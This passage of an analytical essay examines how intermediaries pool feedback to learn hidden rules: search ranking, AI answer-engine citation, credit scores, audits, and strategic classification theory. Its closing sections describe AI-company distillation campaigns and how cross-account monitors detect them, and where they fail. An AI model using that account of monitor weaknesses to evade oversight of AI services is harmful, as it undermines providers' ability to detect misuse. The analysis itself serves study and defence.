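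Google then watches how the site owner reacts. An owner who sees no effect may add more links, and one who sees a drop may remove the new ones. Someone who isn't trying to manipulate the ranking has less reason to do either. If changes to a page repeatedly follow these artificial rank movements, Google can treat that as a sign of manipulation. It can also make a suspicious page's rank swing more widely or add random noise to it, to try to provoke a clearer reaction.

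An optimizer who checks the results after two weeks could conclude that a useful edit had done harm. Undoing the edit would lose the gain and give Google evidence against the page. *SEO Alert*, from the search consultancy Human Level, warned that the method would make it practically impossible to connect an improvement on a page with the page's position in the results.

That is probably too strong for an optimizer who can pool feedback. If every page takes 70 days to respond, the optimizer can edit 50 pages, leave 50 alone and compare them after 70 days. The test still works, but finding a threshold in eight successive steps would take 560 days, rather than eight weeks if the crawler visited weekly. Google might change its formula several times during that period.

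Random responses are more of an obstacle. The patent allows Google to choose one kind of response for a whole site. If it did, 50 edited pages on that site could all move together and provide little more evidence than one page. An optimizer with 50 client sites could edit a page on each and average over the different responses. A lone site owner can't do this, so random responses would hinder lone experimenters more than pools. The optimizer would still have to avoid editing so often that the clients' pages started to look suspicious.

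Neither patent shows that Google ever used the method. The Search Engine Journal writer says that he has experienced its effects and that every search professional has at some point. But pages also fall because competitors improve, Google updates its formula or the crawler is late, and a site owner would find it very hard to tell these causes from a deliberate delay. Google would also have a reason not to use the method, since it would have to show searchers results in an order it did not consider the best.

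### Fewer results and false ones

Google has recently acted against the collection of search results, on which all these methods depend. In January 2025 it launched SearchGuard, which sends a small program to browsers it does not recognize and requires an answer that shows a person is searching. Ordinary browsers answer without the user noticing, while automated tools typically fail. PPC Land reports that Google said it spent millions of dollars and tens of thousands of hours of work on SearchGuard.

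Google also limited each request to ten results. A company that wants the top 100, as Su and colleagues did, must now make ten requests instead of one, and the list often ends before position 100. In *Why Google ranking data collection is changing*, Beus (2026) suggests that Google mainly wants to keep its index away from rivals such as ChatGPT and from developers of open-weight AI models. Beus, whose company SISTRIX sells ranking data, thinks rank trackers suffer the consequences without being the target.

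In September 2026 Google began to answer some automated queries with results that looked genuine but differed substantially from what people saw. Rank trackers found this harder to deal with than a block. *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools* (Schwartz, 2026) dates the improvement in Google's defences to about 13 September. *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that many tools were still struggling a month later. The tracking company DemandSphere received wrong results in 11% of its daily checks, according to *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026).

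Another tracking company, Nozzle, found swapped results on 8% of pages. On 58.6% of those pages, the site it was tracking had disappeared from the top ten, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*. These figures imply a false disappearance in about 4.7% of checks. If an optimizer ran 1,000 checks in a day and ten client pages really had dropped out of the top ten, the data would also show about 47 false disappearances, so more than four in five alarms would be wrong.

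A tracker can see the gap left by a blocked query, but it records a false result as if it were real. *How Rank Trackers Say They Handle Suspect Google Results* (Southern, 2026) reports that trackers have responded by checking suspect results and reprocessing them. If Google swapped results at random, a second check would help a lot, because both results would be false only 0.64% of the time. But if Google recognizes the tracker's software, the second result may well be false too.

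False results should distort tests based on controlled edits less than they distort daily reports. If they affect edited and unedited pages equally, they add noise to the comparison but do not favour either group, and a larger sample can make up for the noise. Beus maintains that SISTRIX's data on the top ten remain reliable, though the company has an interest in saying so.

Google has had less success in court. In December 2025 it sued SerpApi, a Texas company that collects and sells search results. Google's general counsel set out the complaint in *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping* (DeLaine Prado, 2025). Google accused SerpApi of getting round SearchGuard to take other people's copyrighted content from the results. According to *Google Sues SerpApi* (2025), Google estimated that SerpApi sent hundreds of millions of artificial queries a day and said the volume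 had grown by as much as 25,000% in two years. SerpApi replied that public search data should be accessible and that Google had built its own business by copying other people's pages.

The case matters to optimizers who have never dealt with SerpApi because Google asked for an order to destroy the company's technology, which could disrupt optimization tools, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Files DMCA Suit Targeting SerpApi’s SERP Scraping*. In July 2026 the judge dismissed Google's claims but let it file again. *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* (Southern, 2026) explains that blocking automated access to public search results is not enough by itself to count as copyright protection under the DMCA.

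Google amended its complaint, and in November the judge dismissed that version too. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's practices were lawful. Google had until 30 November to try again. For now, Google's technical defences restrict pooling more than the law does.

### What AI answer engines cite

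Many people now ask questions of AI answer engines, which write an answer and cite a few pages to support it. Optimizers have begun to sell advice on how to get cited, and the hidden criterion is whatever leads a language model to cite one page over another.

*CHASE* (2026) shows how an outsider can study a hidden ranking rule. A language model ranks documents for each query, on subjects that include shopping, books and news. Its ranking can depend on the order of the documents it receives, so the researchers shuffle them five times and average the ranks. They then describe each document by 25 features, such as its readability, how often it cites sources and how many statistics it contains, and estimate how strongly each feature is associated with a high rank. They treat the five strongest features as the inferred rule and pass it to the next stage of their system.

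This is close to what Su and colleagues did with 17 features, and it has the same weakness, since features that correlate with a high rank may not cause it. But the researchers run the ranking model themselves, so they can repeat a query as often as they like without SearchGuard blocking them. Optimizers can do the same with any model they have access to, but the results are useful only if the answer engine they care about favors similar features.

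The best-known measurements come from Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term "generative engine optimization". In a 2024 paper, they tested nine ways of editing pages and measured how much of an AI-generated answer drew on each page and how early that material appeared. The best edits raised this measure by up to about 40%. Adding quotations, statistics and citations worked well, while repeating keywords, an old search engine tactic, did little or nothing.

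Much of one page's gain came at the expense of others. When all the pages added citations, those that had ranked fifth in the search results more than doubled their visibility, while those that had ranked first lost about 30%. The researchers used an answer engine they had built around a 2023 language model, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. Still, the experiment shows that an outsider with repeated access to a model can find edits that raise a page's visibility without knowing anything about the model's weights.

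### Credit scores and factory audits

Consultants in other fields also learn from repeated contact with a measurer, but their work can become fraudulent. American credit-repair firms, for example, paid cardholders with long, clean records to add strangers as authorized users, who can use a credit card without being liable for the debt. The card's history usually appears on the authorized user's credit file too, and the firms charged the strangers, who often never received a card, for the better score. This practice became known as piggybacking.

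The firms could compare clients' scores before and after the addition, and repeat the experiment with accounts of different ages and credit limits. In 2010, Federal Reserve economists Brevoort, Avery and Canner studied a large sample of credit records and found that piggybacking could raise scores materially, with the largest gains for people who had short histories or few accounts. That makes sense, because one old account raises the average account age far more when a file has few other accounts.

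FICO, which makes the most widely used American credit score, announced in 2007 that its next version would ignore authorized-user accounts. This would have stopped piggybacking but also hurt people who had built up a history on a spouse's card. American lending rules require lenders that use credit histories to consider cards that spouses share. In 2008 FICO reversed its decision and said it had found a way to keep the accounts in the score while reducing the effect of the rented ones. The piggybacking firms had discovered a real property of the score by observing it, but they exploited it deceptively by presenting a stranger as someone the cardholder trusted.

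Factory consultants rely much more on fraud. Western brands send auditors to check whether their suppliers respect limits on working hours and pay the legal minimum wage. The standards are usually public, but a factory does not know in advance which records the auditors will compare or what they will ask workers. A consultant who has prepared many factories for audits knows both.

In 2006 BusinessWeek reported on a Chinese factory that made pens for Walmart and risked losing the contract after failing three audits. The factory paid about $5,000 to a consultancy, which explained how to create authentic-looking false records and advised managers to keep workers with grievances away on audit day. The factory passed, and one of its administrators told the magazine that the factory had not changed its practices.

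The magazine also quoted a compliance manager at an unnamed multinational company, who said that the share of Chinese suppliers caught submitting false payroll records had risen from 46% to 75% in four years. This is one person's figure, and better detection could explain part of the increase. It also excludes suppliers who were never caught.

Consultants learn which documents auditors compare, and which workers they tend to interview, through repeated contact with audits. An honest consultant could use this knowledge to help a factory put its records in order. Inventing timecards is fraud with or without knowledge of the auditors' methods, but a forger who knows what they will cross-check is much harder to catch.

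## When a partly learned secret is worse than a published rule

In the cases so far, measurers have lost more as outsiders learned more about a hidden criterion. But a measurer can sometimes make fewer errors by publishing the whole rule, because people who only partly know it also act on their mistakes about it. Strategic classification, the theory of decision rules applied to people who change their features to get a better decision, helps to work out when publishing is better.

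### A lender's cutoff

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, whose credit scores run evenly from 0 to 100. Those with at least 60 will repay a loan and the others will not. A loan is worth $1,000 to every applicant, and each extra point costs $100, for example in fees for credit cards that don't improve the applicant's ability to repay. An applicant will therefore buy up to 10 points, but only if that is enough to reach the lender's cutoff.

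If the lender publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone between 50 and 60 buys enough points to reach it, and the lender wrongly approves 100 people. If it publishes a cutoff of 70 instead, only applicants who start at 60 or above can afford to reach it. The lender then makes no mistakes, though the 100 creditworthy applicants between 60 and 70 spend about $50,000 on points.

Suppose the lender hides the cutoff of 70, and applicants conclude from other people's results that it is 68. Those between 60 and 68 buy just enough points to reach 68, and those between 68 and 70 think they already qualify. The lender denies all of them. Only 20 applicants have scores between the believed cutoff and the real one, but 100 lose their loans. If applicants believe the cutoff is 73, those between 60 and 63 think it is out of reach and give up, so 30 lose their loans.

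| Actual cutoff | Cutoff applicants believe in | Wrongly approved | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, published | 60 | 10% | 0% |
| 70, published | 70 | 0% | 0% |
| 70, hidden | 68 | 0% | 10% |
| 70, hidden | 73 | 0% | 3% |
| 60, hidden | 58 | 0% | 0% |
| 60, hidden | 61 | 9% | 0% |

A lender who hides a cutoff of 60 does very well while applicants aim slightly too low, but badly once they aim high enough. The cutoff of 70, in contrast, works only if creditworthy applicants know where it is.

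### The price of opacity

People pool data to estimate such rules. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected data from the German public to reconstruct the secret score of the credit bureau SCHUFA. The paper examines what happens to a firm that builds a rule to withstand gaming but still hides it.

They define the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their estimate of a rule, minus the error rate when people respond to the rule itself. For the lender whose applicants believe the cutoff is 68 when it is 70, this difference is 10 percentage points.

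They also prove that the price is positive whenever hiding the rule changes the result for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Each changed result either corrects one of the published rule's errors or creates a new one, so there can't be more corrections than the published rule had errors. If the published rule is wrong about 4% of applicants and hiding it changes the result for 10%, then at most 4% of applicants have an error corrected and at least 6% get a new one, so the price is at least 2 percentage points.

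In Ghalme and colleagues' model, every result that changes when a rule is hidden goes from approval to denial. Hiding a good rule therefore mostly hurts qualified people. Hiding a bad one can keep out people who would have gamed it, and the rule then makes fewer errors than it would if published. Ghalme and colleagues produced such a case in a simulation. They also note that a hidden rule that ignores gaming can beat the best published rule. The hidden cutoff of 60 could do so if the published alternative were less than perfect.

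Secrecy hurts the lender here because it can no longer predict how applicants will respond. It chose 70 because it expected creditworthy applicants to climb to 70. If it knew they would believe the cutoff was 68 regardless of where it was, the lender could set it at 68 and misjudge only the 2% who started between 58 and 60. A lender that hides its rule usually can't know what applicants believe.

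Ghalme and colleagues first simulated people with a single feature, who each estimated the cutoff from a sample of other people's results. With the smallest samples, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points compared with publishing it. Once people saw about 30 results, their estimates were almost exact, but the increase in error levelled off at about 30 points. This is probably because people in the model move only as far as they think they must. Even accurate estimates are often slightly too low, and an applicant who stops just short of the cutoff still fails.

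They then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American platform where people lend to each other, each described by six features such as card use and length of credit history. When simulated users knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule that nobody gamed. When users had to estimate it from a few results, accuracy fell by about 9 points. Even when each user had 4,096 results, accuracy was about 4 points lower than under a published rule.

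The researchers calculated how each user would respond rather than observing real responses, and they took Prosper's own credit grade as the right answer, not whether the user repaid. Real applicants would probably leave a margin of safety, and an adviser who had seen many near misses would recommend one. The 4 points may therefore overstate the harm a well-advised population would do to a lender.

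### When some people know more than others

Prosper also had a social network, which Ghalme and colleagues used to simulate users who learn only from their friends and their friends' friends. One user would have got a loan if she had changed nothing. All but one of the people she could learn from had been unsuccessful, and she lost the loan because of the changes she made in response. Another could have qualified but had few connections, overestimated how much change was needed and did not try. When users saw only a few results, roughly half of the creditworthy ones failed to get loans they would have got under a published rule.

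Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, studied groups that learn only from their own members. If everyone in a group has a salary, for example, they cannot learn from each other how a lender treats irregular income. The changes people make in this model are real improvements, such as paying off debts, so the measurer wants them.

In one example, three features contribute 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 to a person's true quality. One group can learn about features 1 and 3, and another about features 2 and 3. People change each feature in proportion to the weight they think it has. If the measurer uses the true weights, each group improves by (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.56. If both groups knew the whole rule, each would improve by 1. The measurer can shift weight to the third feature, which both groups can learn about, but this raises the improvement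 only to about 0.58.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that, if two groups face the same costs, the gap between their improvements is no larger than the distance between the parts of the true rule that each group can see. The gap may be far smaller than this limit. In Taiwanese credit data, the limit was about 0.5 for groups divided by age or by education, but the gap was 0.34 for age and only 0.05 for education. They also show that unequal information can leave a group worse off than before only if the groups' costs differ too.

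Differences in cost are the subject of Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*. Everyone in their main model gets an equally noisy estimate of the rule, but one group can change its features more cheaply. For naive people, who take the estimate at face value, the model with a single feature reduces to

average benefit = (w² − σ²) ÷ 2c,

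where w is the true weight of the feature, σ is the typical error in people's estimates and c reflects how costly the feature is to change. If the error is larger than the weight, people lose on average by acting on what they have heard. Those with low costs lose most, because they change most.

A certain level of noise can therefore give the two groups equal benefits. In a two-feature example that Avasarala and colleagues plot, this happens when the typical error is about 0.67. But their formula then gives each group a benefit of only about 0.03, so both are worse off than under a published rule, which gives them 0.38 and 0.17.

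People who weigh a noisy estimate against their earlier beliefs overreact less, and the gap between the groups does not grow without limit. If those earlier beliefs are vague enough, the low-cost group's lead shrinks and then grows as the information gets noisier, so it is smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

### What a paid intermediary adds to the gap

None of these papers models a paid intermediary, so what follows is inference from their formulas. In this example, a feature has a true weight of 1 and a typical error of 0.8, and two groups have costs of 1 and 3. An adviser then offers to sell the exact rule for a fee of 0.20.

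| Situation | Low-cost group | High-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone relies on a noisy estimate | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| The adviser sells the exact rule | 0.30 after the fee | 0.06 |
| The measurer publishes the rule | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Exact knowledge is worth an extra 0.32 to the low-cost group and 0.11 to the other, so only the low-cost group buys it. That group's benefit rises from three to five times the other group's. Publishing restores the three-to-one ratio and leaves both groups better off than the adviser does, although the absolute gap is then at its widest. The legal scholars Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, call gaming sold as a service a "pay-to-win" feature, a description that fits the middle row.

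Cheap advice could have the opposite effect. An adviser with varied clients can tell someone how a lender treats irregular income even if none of that person's friends has an irregular income. Nearly all the Italian sole proprietors described earlier had an accountant, though some accountants surely knew more than others.

Whether revealing a hidden rule helps or hurts the measurer depends on the rule. An adviser who reveals a lender's hidden cutoff of 70 helps the lender, because creditworthy clients stop falling short. Revealing a hidden cutoff of 60 defeats its purpose, because every client between 50 and 60 then gets a loan and defaults.

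### Rules that change and rules that stay the same

When a measurer keeps changing its rule, people may respond to old versions of it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as university applicants rely on earlier years' cutoffs. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

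Hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the measurer's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 10 if γ is 0.9. The measurer may find the right rule and still misjudge people who are responding to earlier ones. If γ is 0.9 and the history is long, the old rules keep more than half the total weight until the new one has been in use for seven rounds.

In other settings, the bound grows by a factor that Shao and colleagues call k_in, the largest number of different starting profiles that people can disguise as the same one. Under a published rule, applicants with no chance of acceptance have no reason to change their features, so the measurer sees their true features and can learn from a wrongful denial. Under a hidden rule, they may change their features anyway, so the application could have come from someone with any of up to k_in starting profiles.

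These are worst cases, in which people arrive in the most damaging order and the measurer never randomizes. They also assume that a perfect rule exists. A measurer with only a few candidate rules can limit its mistakes to about the number of candidates. A lender's actual losses could be far smaller, and an intermediary that promptly tells clients about a new rule would presumably reduce them further, because its clients would rely less on old rules.

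Keeping a rule fixed avoids this problem but gives people time to learn it. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) gives the example of a seller who knows whether demand is high or low. The buyer gets the product free when demand is low and pays 1.50 when it is high, although the product is never worth more than 1 to them. A buyer who doesn't know the level of demand will accept this once, because the chance of getting the product free makes up for the chance of overpaying. After one purchase the buyer knows the level of demand, and never comes back if the price was 1.50.

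Doval and Smolin prove that, when the secret does not change what the product is worth to a given buyer, the seller does at least as well in the long run by revealing it as by any other policy. Their result applies to customers who return indefinitely and are infinitely patient. The paper does not model intermediaries, but one could give a first-time customer much of what a returning customer learns.

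### Where opacity works

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates who cannot tell which topics an examination will cover have to study all of them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, modelled this idea with an employee who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. Under the simple, clear pay schemes they study, the employer cannot get both types of employee, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to work on both tasks. Under the unclear scheme, the employer picks at random between two pay schedules, each favouring a different task, and the employee has to choose how to work without knowing which was picked.

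Suppose an examiner will give topics A and B weights of 80 and 20, or the reverse, with equal probability. A student who learns all of A and none of B gets either 80 marks or 20, while one who learns half of each gets 50 either way. Both average 50 marks, so a student who dislikes risk will study both topics, even if A is slightly easier.

The employer has to pay higher wages to compensate employees for that dislike of risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a clear scheme is better if the employer also knows which task is easier, if employees hardly mind risk, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. The unclear scheme is better if, for example, employees find one task only slightly easier than the other. Because the employees already know both schedules and the odds, pooling past results would not help them predict the next draw.

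A random rule can work worse when people are uncertain about it. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) studies a measurer that draws its rule at random for each applicant. If applicants know only the odds when they respond, the number of mistakes the measurer makes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If they see the drawn rule before responding, the excess per applicant can shrink towards zero. This measurer only wants to classify people correctly, unlike Ederer's employer, who wants effort spread over two tasks.

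A measurer can also reveal part of the truth. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, with its numbers multiplied by 100 here, in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200 and people with at least 190 are qualified. People are willing to raise their scores by up to 100 points if doing so guarantees acceptance. If the measurer publishes a cutoff of 200, the highest possible, everyone who starts at 100 or above can reach it, and the measurer classifies only 55% of people correctly.

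Suppose the measurer says only that the cutoff is either 180 or 200, and people consider 180 nine times as likely. Going from 180 to 200 raises the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points. That is worth 10 points of effort but takes 20, so unqualified people stop at 180. Only people who start above 190 find it worthwhile to go on to 200, and the measurer, which actually uses 200, is right about everyone. An adviser who discovered the real cutoff and told every applicant would bring the accuracy back down to 55%.

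### The legal argument

Cofone and Strandburg, whose conditions for harmful gaming appeared earlier, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. One test in their 2019 article is whether altering a proxy leads to mistaken decisions.

The lender example shows why that test matters. Applicants buy points under both published cutoffs, but the purchases cause mistakes only when the cutoff is 60. A lender that keeps a cutoff of 60 secret because people would game it is right that they would, but it could avoid those mistakes by publishing a cutoff of 70 instead. Its best remaining argument for secrecy is that creditworthy applicants would spend $50,000 on points, which neither the legal test nor the price of opacity includes.

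Other legal scholars, cited by Ederer and colleagues, defend vagueness. Weisbach argued in 2000 that vague tax rules can reduce gaming, and Scott and Triantis argued in 2006 that vague contract terms encourage people to keep to the spirit of an agreement. A vague standard leaves the decision to a judge who can look at the whole case, so an adviser has no fixed cutoff to discover. An experienced adviser may still learn how particular judges decide.

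Van den Boom's *The right to game AI-systems* takes the more radical position that gaming can be legitimate. It proposes a right to game such systems in insurance, health and welfare as a way of contesting their decisions, though it calls the proposal speculative. Sax and Wang's objection to paid services applies here too, because people who could afford an adviser would probably benefit most from such a right.

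### Choosing between the two policies

The cost of gaming largely determines whether a robust published rule exists. If each point costs $100, the lender can keep bad borrowers out by raising the cutoff to 70. If points cost $20, applicants can buy 50 of them, and even the maximum cutoff of 100 lets in everyone who started at 50 or above. The lender could instead hide a cutoff of 60 and hope that few people discover it. Suppose those who discover it buy whatever points they need, and the rest don't change their scores.

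| Points an applicant can afford | Best published cutoff | Errors if published | Errors if hidden at 60 and everyone finds out | Publishing makes fewer errors once this share knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 0% | 10% | anyone |
| 40 | 100 | 0% | 40% | anyone |
| 50 | 100 | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 60 | 100 | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 80 | 100 | 40% | 60% | 67% |

When a rule is hard to game, publishing it is at least as accurate as keeping it secret, even if only a few applicants learn the secret. When gaming is very easy, a published rule is nearly useless, and a hidden one can still be better after half the applicants have learned it. A tax return belongs near the bottom of the table, since changing an entry takes almost no effort. Vague rumours may also lead applicants to aim for the wrong score, which harms a robust rule but protects a weak one.

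The calculation changes if an applicant who climbs from 55 to 60 really becomes able to repay. The lender could then publish the cutoff of 60 and gain good borrowers, so it would want every applicant to know the rule, including those who could not afford an adviser.

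## How measurers limit, detect and forbid pooling

A measurer can influence how long its rule stays secret. In terms of the rough formula given earlier, it can make each observation less informative, or replace the rule before an intermediary has pooled enough feedback to work it out. It can also judge people by different rules, so that one client's results reveal less about how another will be judged, or try to stop the pooling.

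### Giving people less feedback

A test maker that reports whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can give a candidate any of 101 results, so each score provides up to log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits of information. A pass or fail provides at most one bit. If the test maker switches from scores to pass or fail, an intermediary may therefore need about seven times as many clients to learn as much. After that switch, the test maker can reduce the information in each result further only by giving no result at all.

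Someone who missed the pass mark by one point then gets the same letter as someone who missed it by 50. Neither knows whether a second attempt is worthwhile, and neither can spot a marking error.

The right to an explanation conflicts with this defence. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. If a refusal lists the four main reasons from a standard set of 20, there are 4,845 possible combinations, so each letter could provide up to 12 bits instead of one. The real figure is lower because some reasons are much more common than others. A lender can't hide the reasons from a credit-repair firm without also hiding them from the applicant.

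Measurers can also obscure small changes by adding noise to scores. Suppose a measurer adds a random error of typically 10 points to every score. A client who improves an application by three points would still see the score fall 42% of the time. An intermediary that watches 400 clients make the same change can average the results, which reduces the typical error to 0.7 points and makes the three-point gain easy to detect. If the measurer doubled the noise, the intermediary would need 1,600 clients for the same precision.

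As with Google's ranking patent, noise harms individuals most, because they can't average their results with anyone else's. If the pass mark is 60, a candidate who deserves 65 fails 31% of the time with the smaller noise and 40% with the larger. The measurer could avoid these mistakes by using the true score to decide who passes and adding noise only to the reported score, but it would then give people false information about themselves.

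A delay is harder for a pool to overcome because extra clients do not shorten it. Battaglini and colleagues found that the average Italian return was 3.9 years old when the agency audited it, and that nearly nine in ten audited returns were at least three years old. In most cases, the delay would outlast the three-year rule in the earlier example, although the agency does not delay audits to protect its rule.

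The delay harms taxpayers. A shopkeeper who misreads a rule may repeat the mistake in four returns before anyone points it out. Holding back scores does little to protect a test maker's questions, because candidates have already seen them.

### Changing the rule sooner

In the earlier example of a pool of 300 test questions, 14 people who remembered half of what they saw could reconstruct about half the pool. An organized group that sends ten people a week to take the test would know half the questions after about ten days. To keep the leak below that level, the test maker would have to replace the whole pool 37 times a year, which would take about 11,000 new questions.

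If the group sends 20 people a week instead, the test maker needs about 22,000 questions. At $1,000 a question, this adds $11 million to its annual costs. The group pays for 520 more tests a year, which at $200 each is about $100,000. Replacing questions can therefore keep the test maker ahead of a few friends, but against a large group its costs grow much faster than the group's.

Frequently replacing test questions also makes fairness harder to check, because candidates in different weeks answer different questions and the test maker has less time to find out whether one set is harder. Changing a rule instead of a question also penalizes people who relied on the old rule. A lender that explains a refusal in March and changes its formula in June may have told the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

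Some measurers can't change their secret criteria before an intermediary uncovers them. Taxpayers, for example, file once a year, and the firm with 100,000 clients in the earlier calculation needed less than one filing season to estimate the audit rate.

### Judging people by different criteria

A tax authority could write ten versions of its audit rule and secretly assign each taxpayer to one. An adviser with 500 clients would then have about 50 under each version. Even if the adviser knew each client's version, collecting the 3,550 client-years from the earlier example for one version would take 71 years instead of seven. The firm with 100,000 clients would have about 10,000 under each version and would need about four months. Not knowing the assignments would slow both down more, because results from all ten versions would be mixed together.

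At the extreme, every taxpayer has a personal rule. The authority that audits every dentist who reports less than $90,000 could instead give each dentist a secret threshold between $80,000 and $100,000, with all values equally likely. An adviser with enough dentists as clients would learn the range but not any particular client's threshold. A client who reported $90,001 would avoid an audit only about half the time. To be safe, the client would have to report $100,000, about $10,000 more than before.

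The personal thresholds make gaming more expensive but don't prevent it, because pooling still reveals whatever the rules have in common. With a wider range of thresholds, pooling would reveal less, but the thresholds would also be less closely tied to evasion. The authority chose a threshold because low reported incomes are suspicious, and they are equally suspicious for every dentist.

Giving people different thresholds also treats equal cases unequally. Two honest dentists who both earned $90,000 might have thresholds of $85,000 and $95,000, and only the second would face an audit, for falling below the threshold. The authority would find it hard to justify the difference to that dentist. It could redraw the thresholds every year so that nobody was permanently unlucky, which would amount to a lottery with odds that depend on income. That would be easier to defend, but a large pool could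 work out the odds.

Tests suit this approach better because many different questions measure the same ability. A test maker can use exposure control to give candidates different questions, then adjust for difficulty. Randomly removing rubric criteria applies a similar idea to AI training.

### Why a cap on each party fails

A cap limits how much feedback one party receives, but a pool can learn from the feedback all its members receive. If N parties may each make c attempts a week, the pool gets N × c attempts a week.

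The ImageNet challenge, a competition in which programs identify objects in photographs, let each team send results at most twice a week to a server that compared them with hidden answers. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in about 24 weeks. The rule allowed a team about 48 submissions in that time, but a cap applied to each account would have allowed 1,440 from 30 accounts, so it did almost nothing to restrain the team.

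The ImageNet organizers explained that the extra feedback helped in two ways. The team could pick the best of many similar programs by their test scores, and it could use the test to decide what to work on next. The first advantage was probably small. If equally good programs' scores differ only by luck, with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points, the best of 200 will appear about 0.55 points better than it is, compared with about 0.45 points for the best of 48. Using feedback from the hidden answers to guide months of research could have helped much more.

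*A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes Ren Wu, who led the team, arguing that the limit applied to each individual and that the team's paper had five authors. By that reading, the team could have made about 240 submissions in 24 weeks. But it made more than 40 in five days in March, when five people were allowed at most 20 even if those days fell in two different weeks. The team apologized, and the organizers asked it to stay out of the challenge for 12 months.

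AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale. A rival can buy access to a company's model and use the answers to train its own, a method known as distillation. The rival wants to copy an ability rather than game a score, but it also learns something hidden by combining the outputs of many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign, attributed to Alibaba, that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A daily cap might have reduced the average of roughly 850 exchanges per account.

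A cap would not have slowed another network in the same report. Its 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or fewer than six a day each. To hold that network to 1,000 requests a day, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to about one request every five days, which would have made the service useless to honest customers.

A cap works better if the measurer can tie accounts to people. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), OpenAI began in early November to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. Such identity checks can stop one person from posing as thirty, but they don't stop a tax adviser from pooling feedback from clients, who really are different people.

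### Looking for groups of accounts

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (October 2026) tests whether a company can recognize a group from its questions alone. The study's monitor profiles the topics each account asks about and compares each profile with the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic. It then looks for accounts whose profiles depart from normal in the same direction. The monitor raises an alarm if the most distinctive group stands out more than almost any group did in earlier weeks.

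The study used about a million messages from real chat users to develop the monitor. To simulate a campaign, it replaced 50 real accounts with 50 cooperating ones. Together they sent about 1,640 questions a week, or 33 each, so no single account looked unusually busy. The study then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of data that had not been used to develop it.

Three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns, which sent questions from a public set of maths problems, in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. In the earlier development weeks, monitors that looked at one account at a time had caught almost nothing. The sample is small, so even a monitor that caught a campaign in all 17 weeks could have a true detection rate of about 84%. Still, this is strong evidence that looking across accounts can reveal pooling that isn't visible in any single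 account.

However, the test was much easier than a real search. The cooperating accounts made up 14% to 50% of those the monitor examined, whereas 50 cooperating accounts in a service with 100,000 would make up 0.05%. In larger simulated populations, where cooperating accounts made up 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor both kept false alarms low and caught most campaigns.

The campaign's 50 accounts still stood out when the test was applied to them, but the monitor could no longer find them, because 10,000 accounts contain about 10¹³⁵ different groups of 50, far too many to check.

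Honest groups can look like campaigns to a monitor. Simulated teams that used three or ten accounts to run a standard maths test set off one version of the monitor in about 80% of the development weeks, as often as the campaigns did. The study proves that if an honest group with the same behaviour as a campaign turns up in a share π of weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, a monitor that sees only the questions can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If such teams appear in 10% of weeks and the company accepts false alarms in 1%, it can catch at most 10% of the campaigns that behave like them.

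A company can find the rest of a group more easily once it has identified some members. When the monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of them, although it was given the campaign's size and used thresholds set with hindsight.

Timing can also help reveal pooling. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, describes eight automated workers that share 40 accounts. At most eight accounts are busy at once, however the workers choose them, while the number busy among 40 unrelated users would vary much more. Khilar started with 20% of a group's accounts and ranked other accounts by how closely their timing was linked to that of the first set. Within 20 minutes, for several kinds of sharing, an account from the group ranked above an outside account 92% to 100% of the time.

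A company that spreads its own work over ten accounts produces the same pattern, so the method can show that accounts share machinery, but not why. The problem is worse for a tax authority, because an adviser's clients have an obvious innocent reason to file similar returns.

### The networks that AI companies reported

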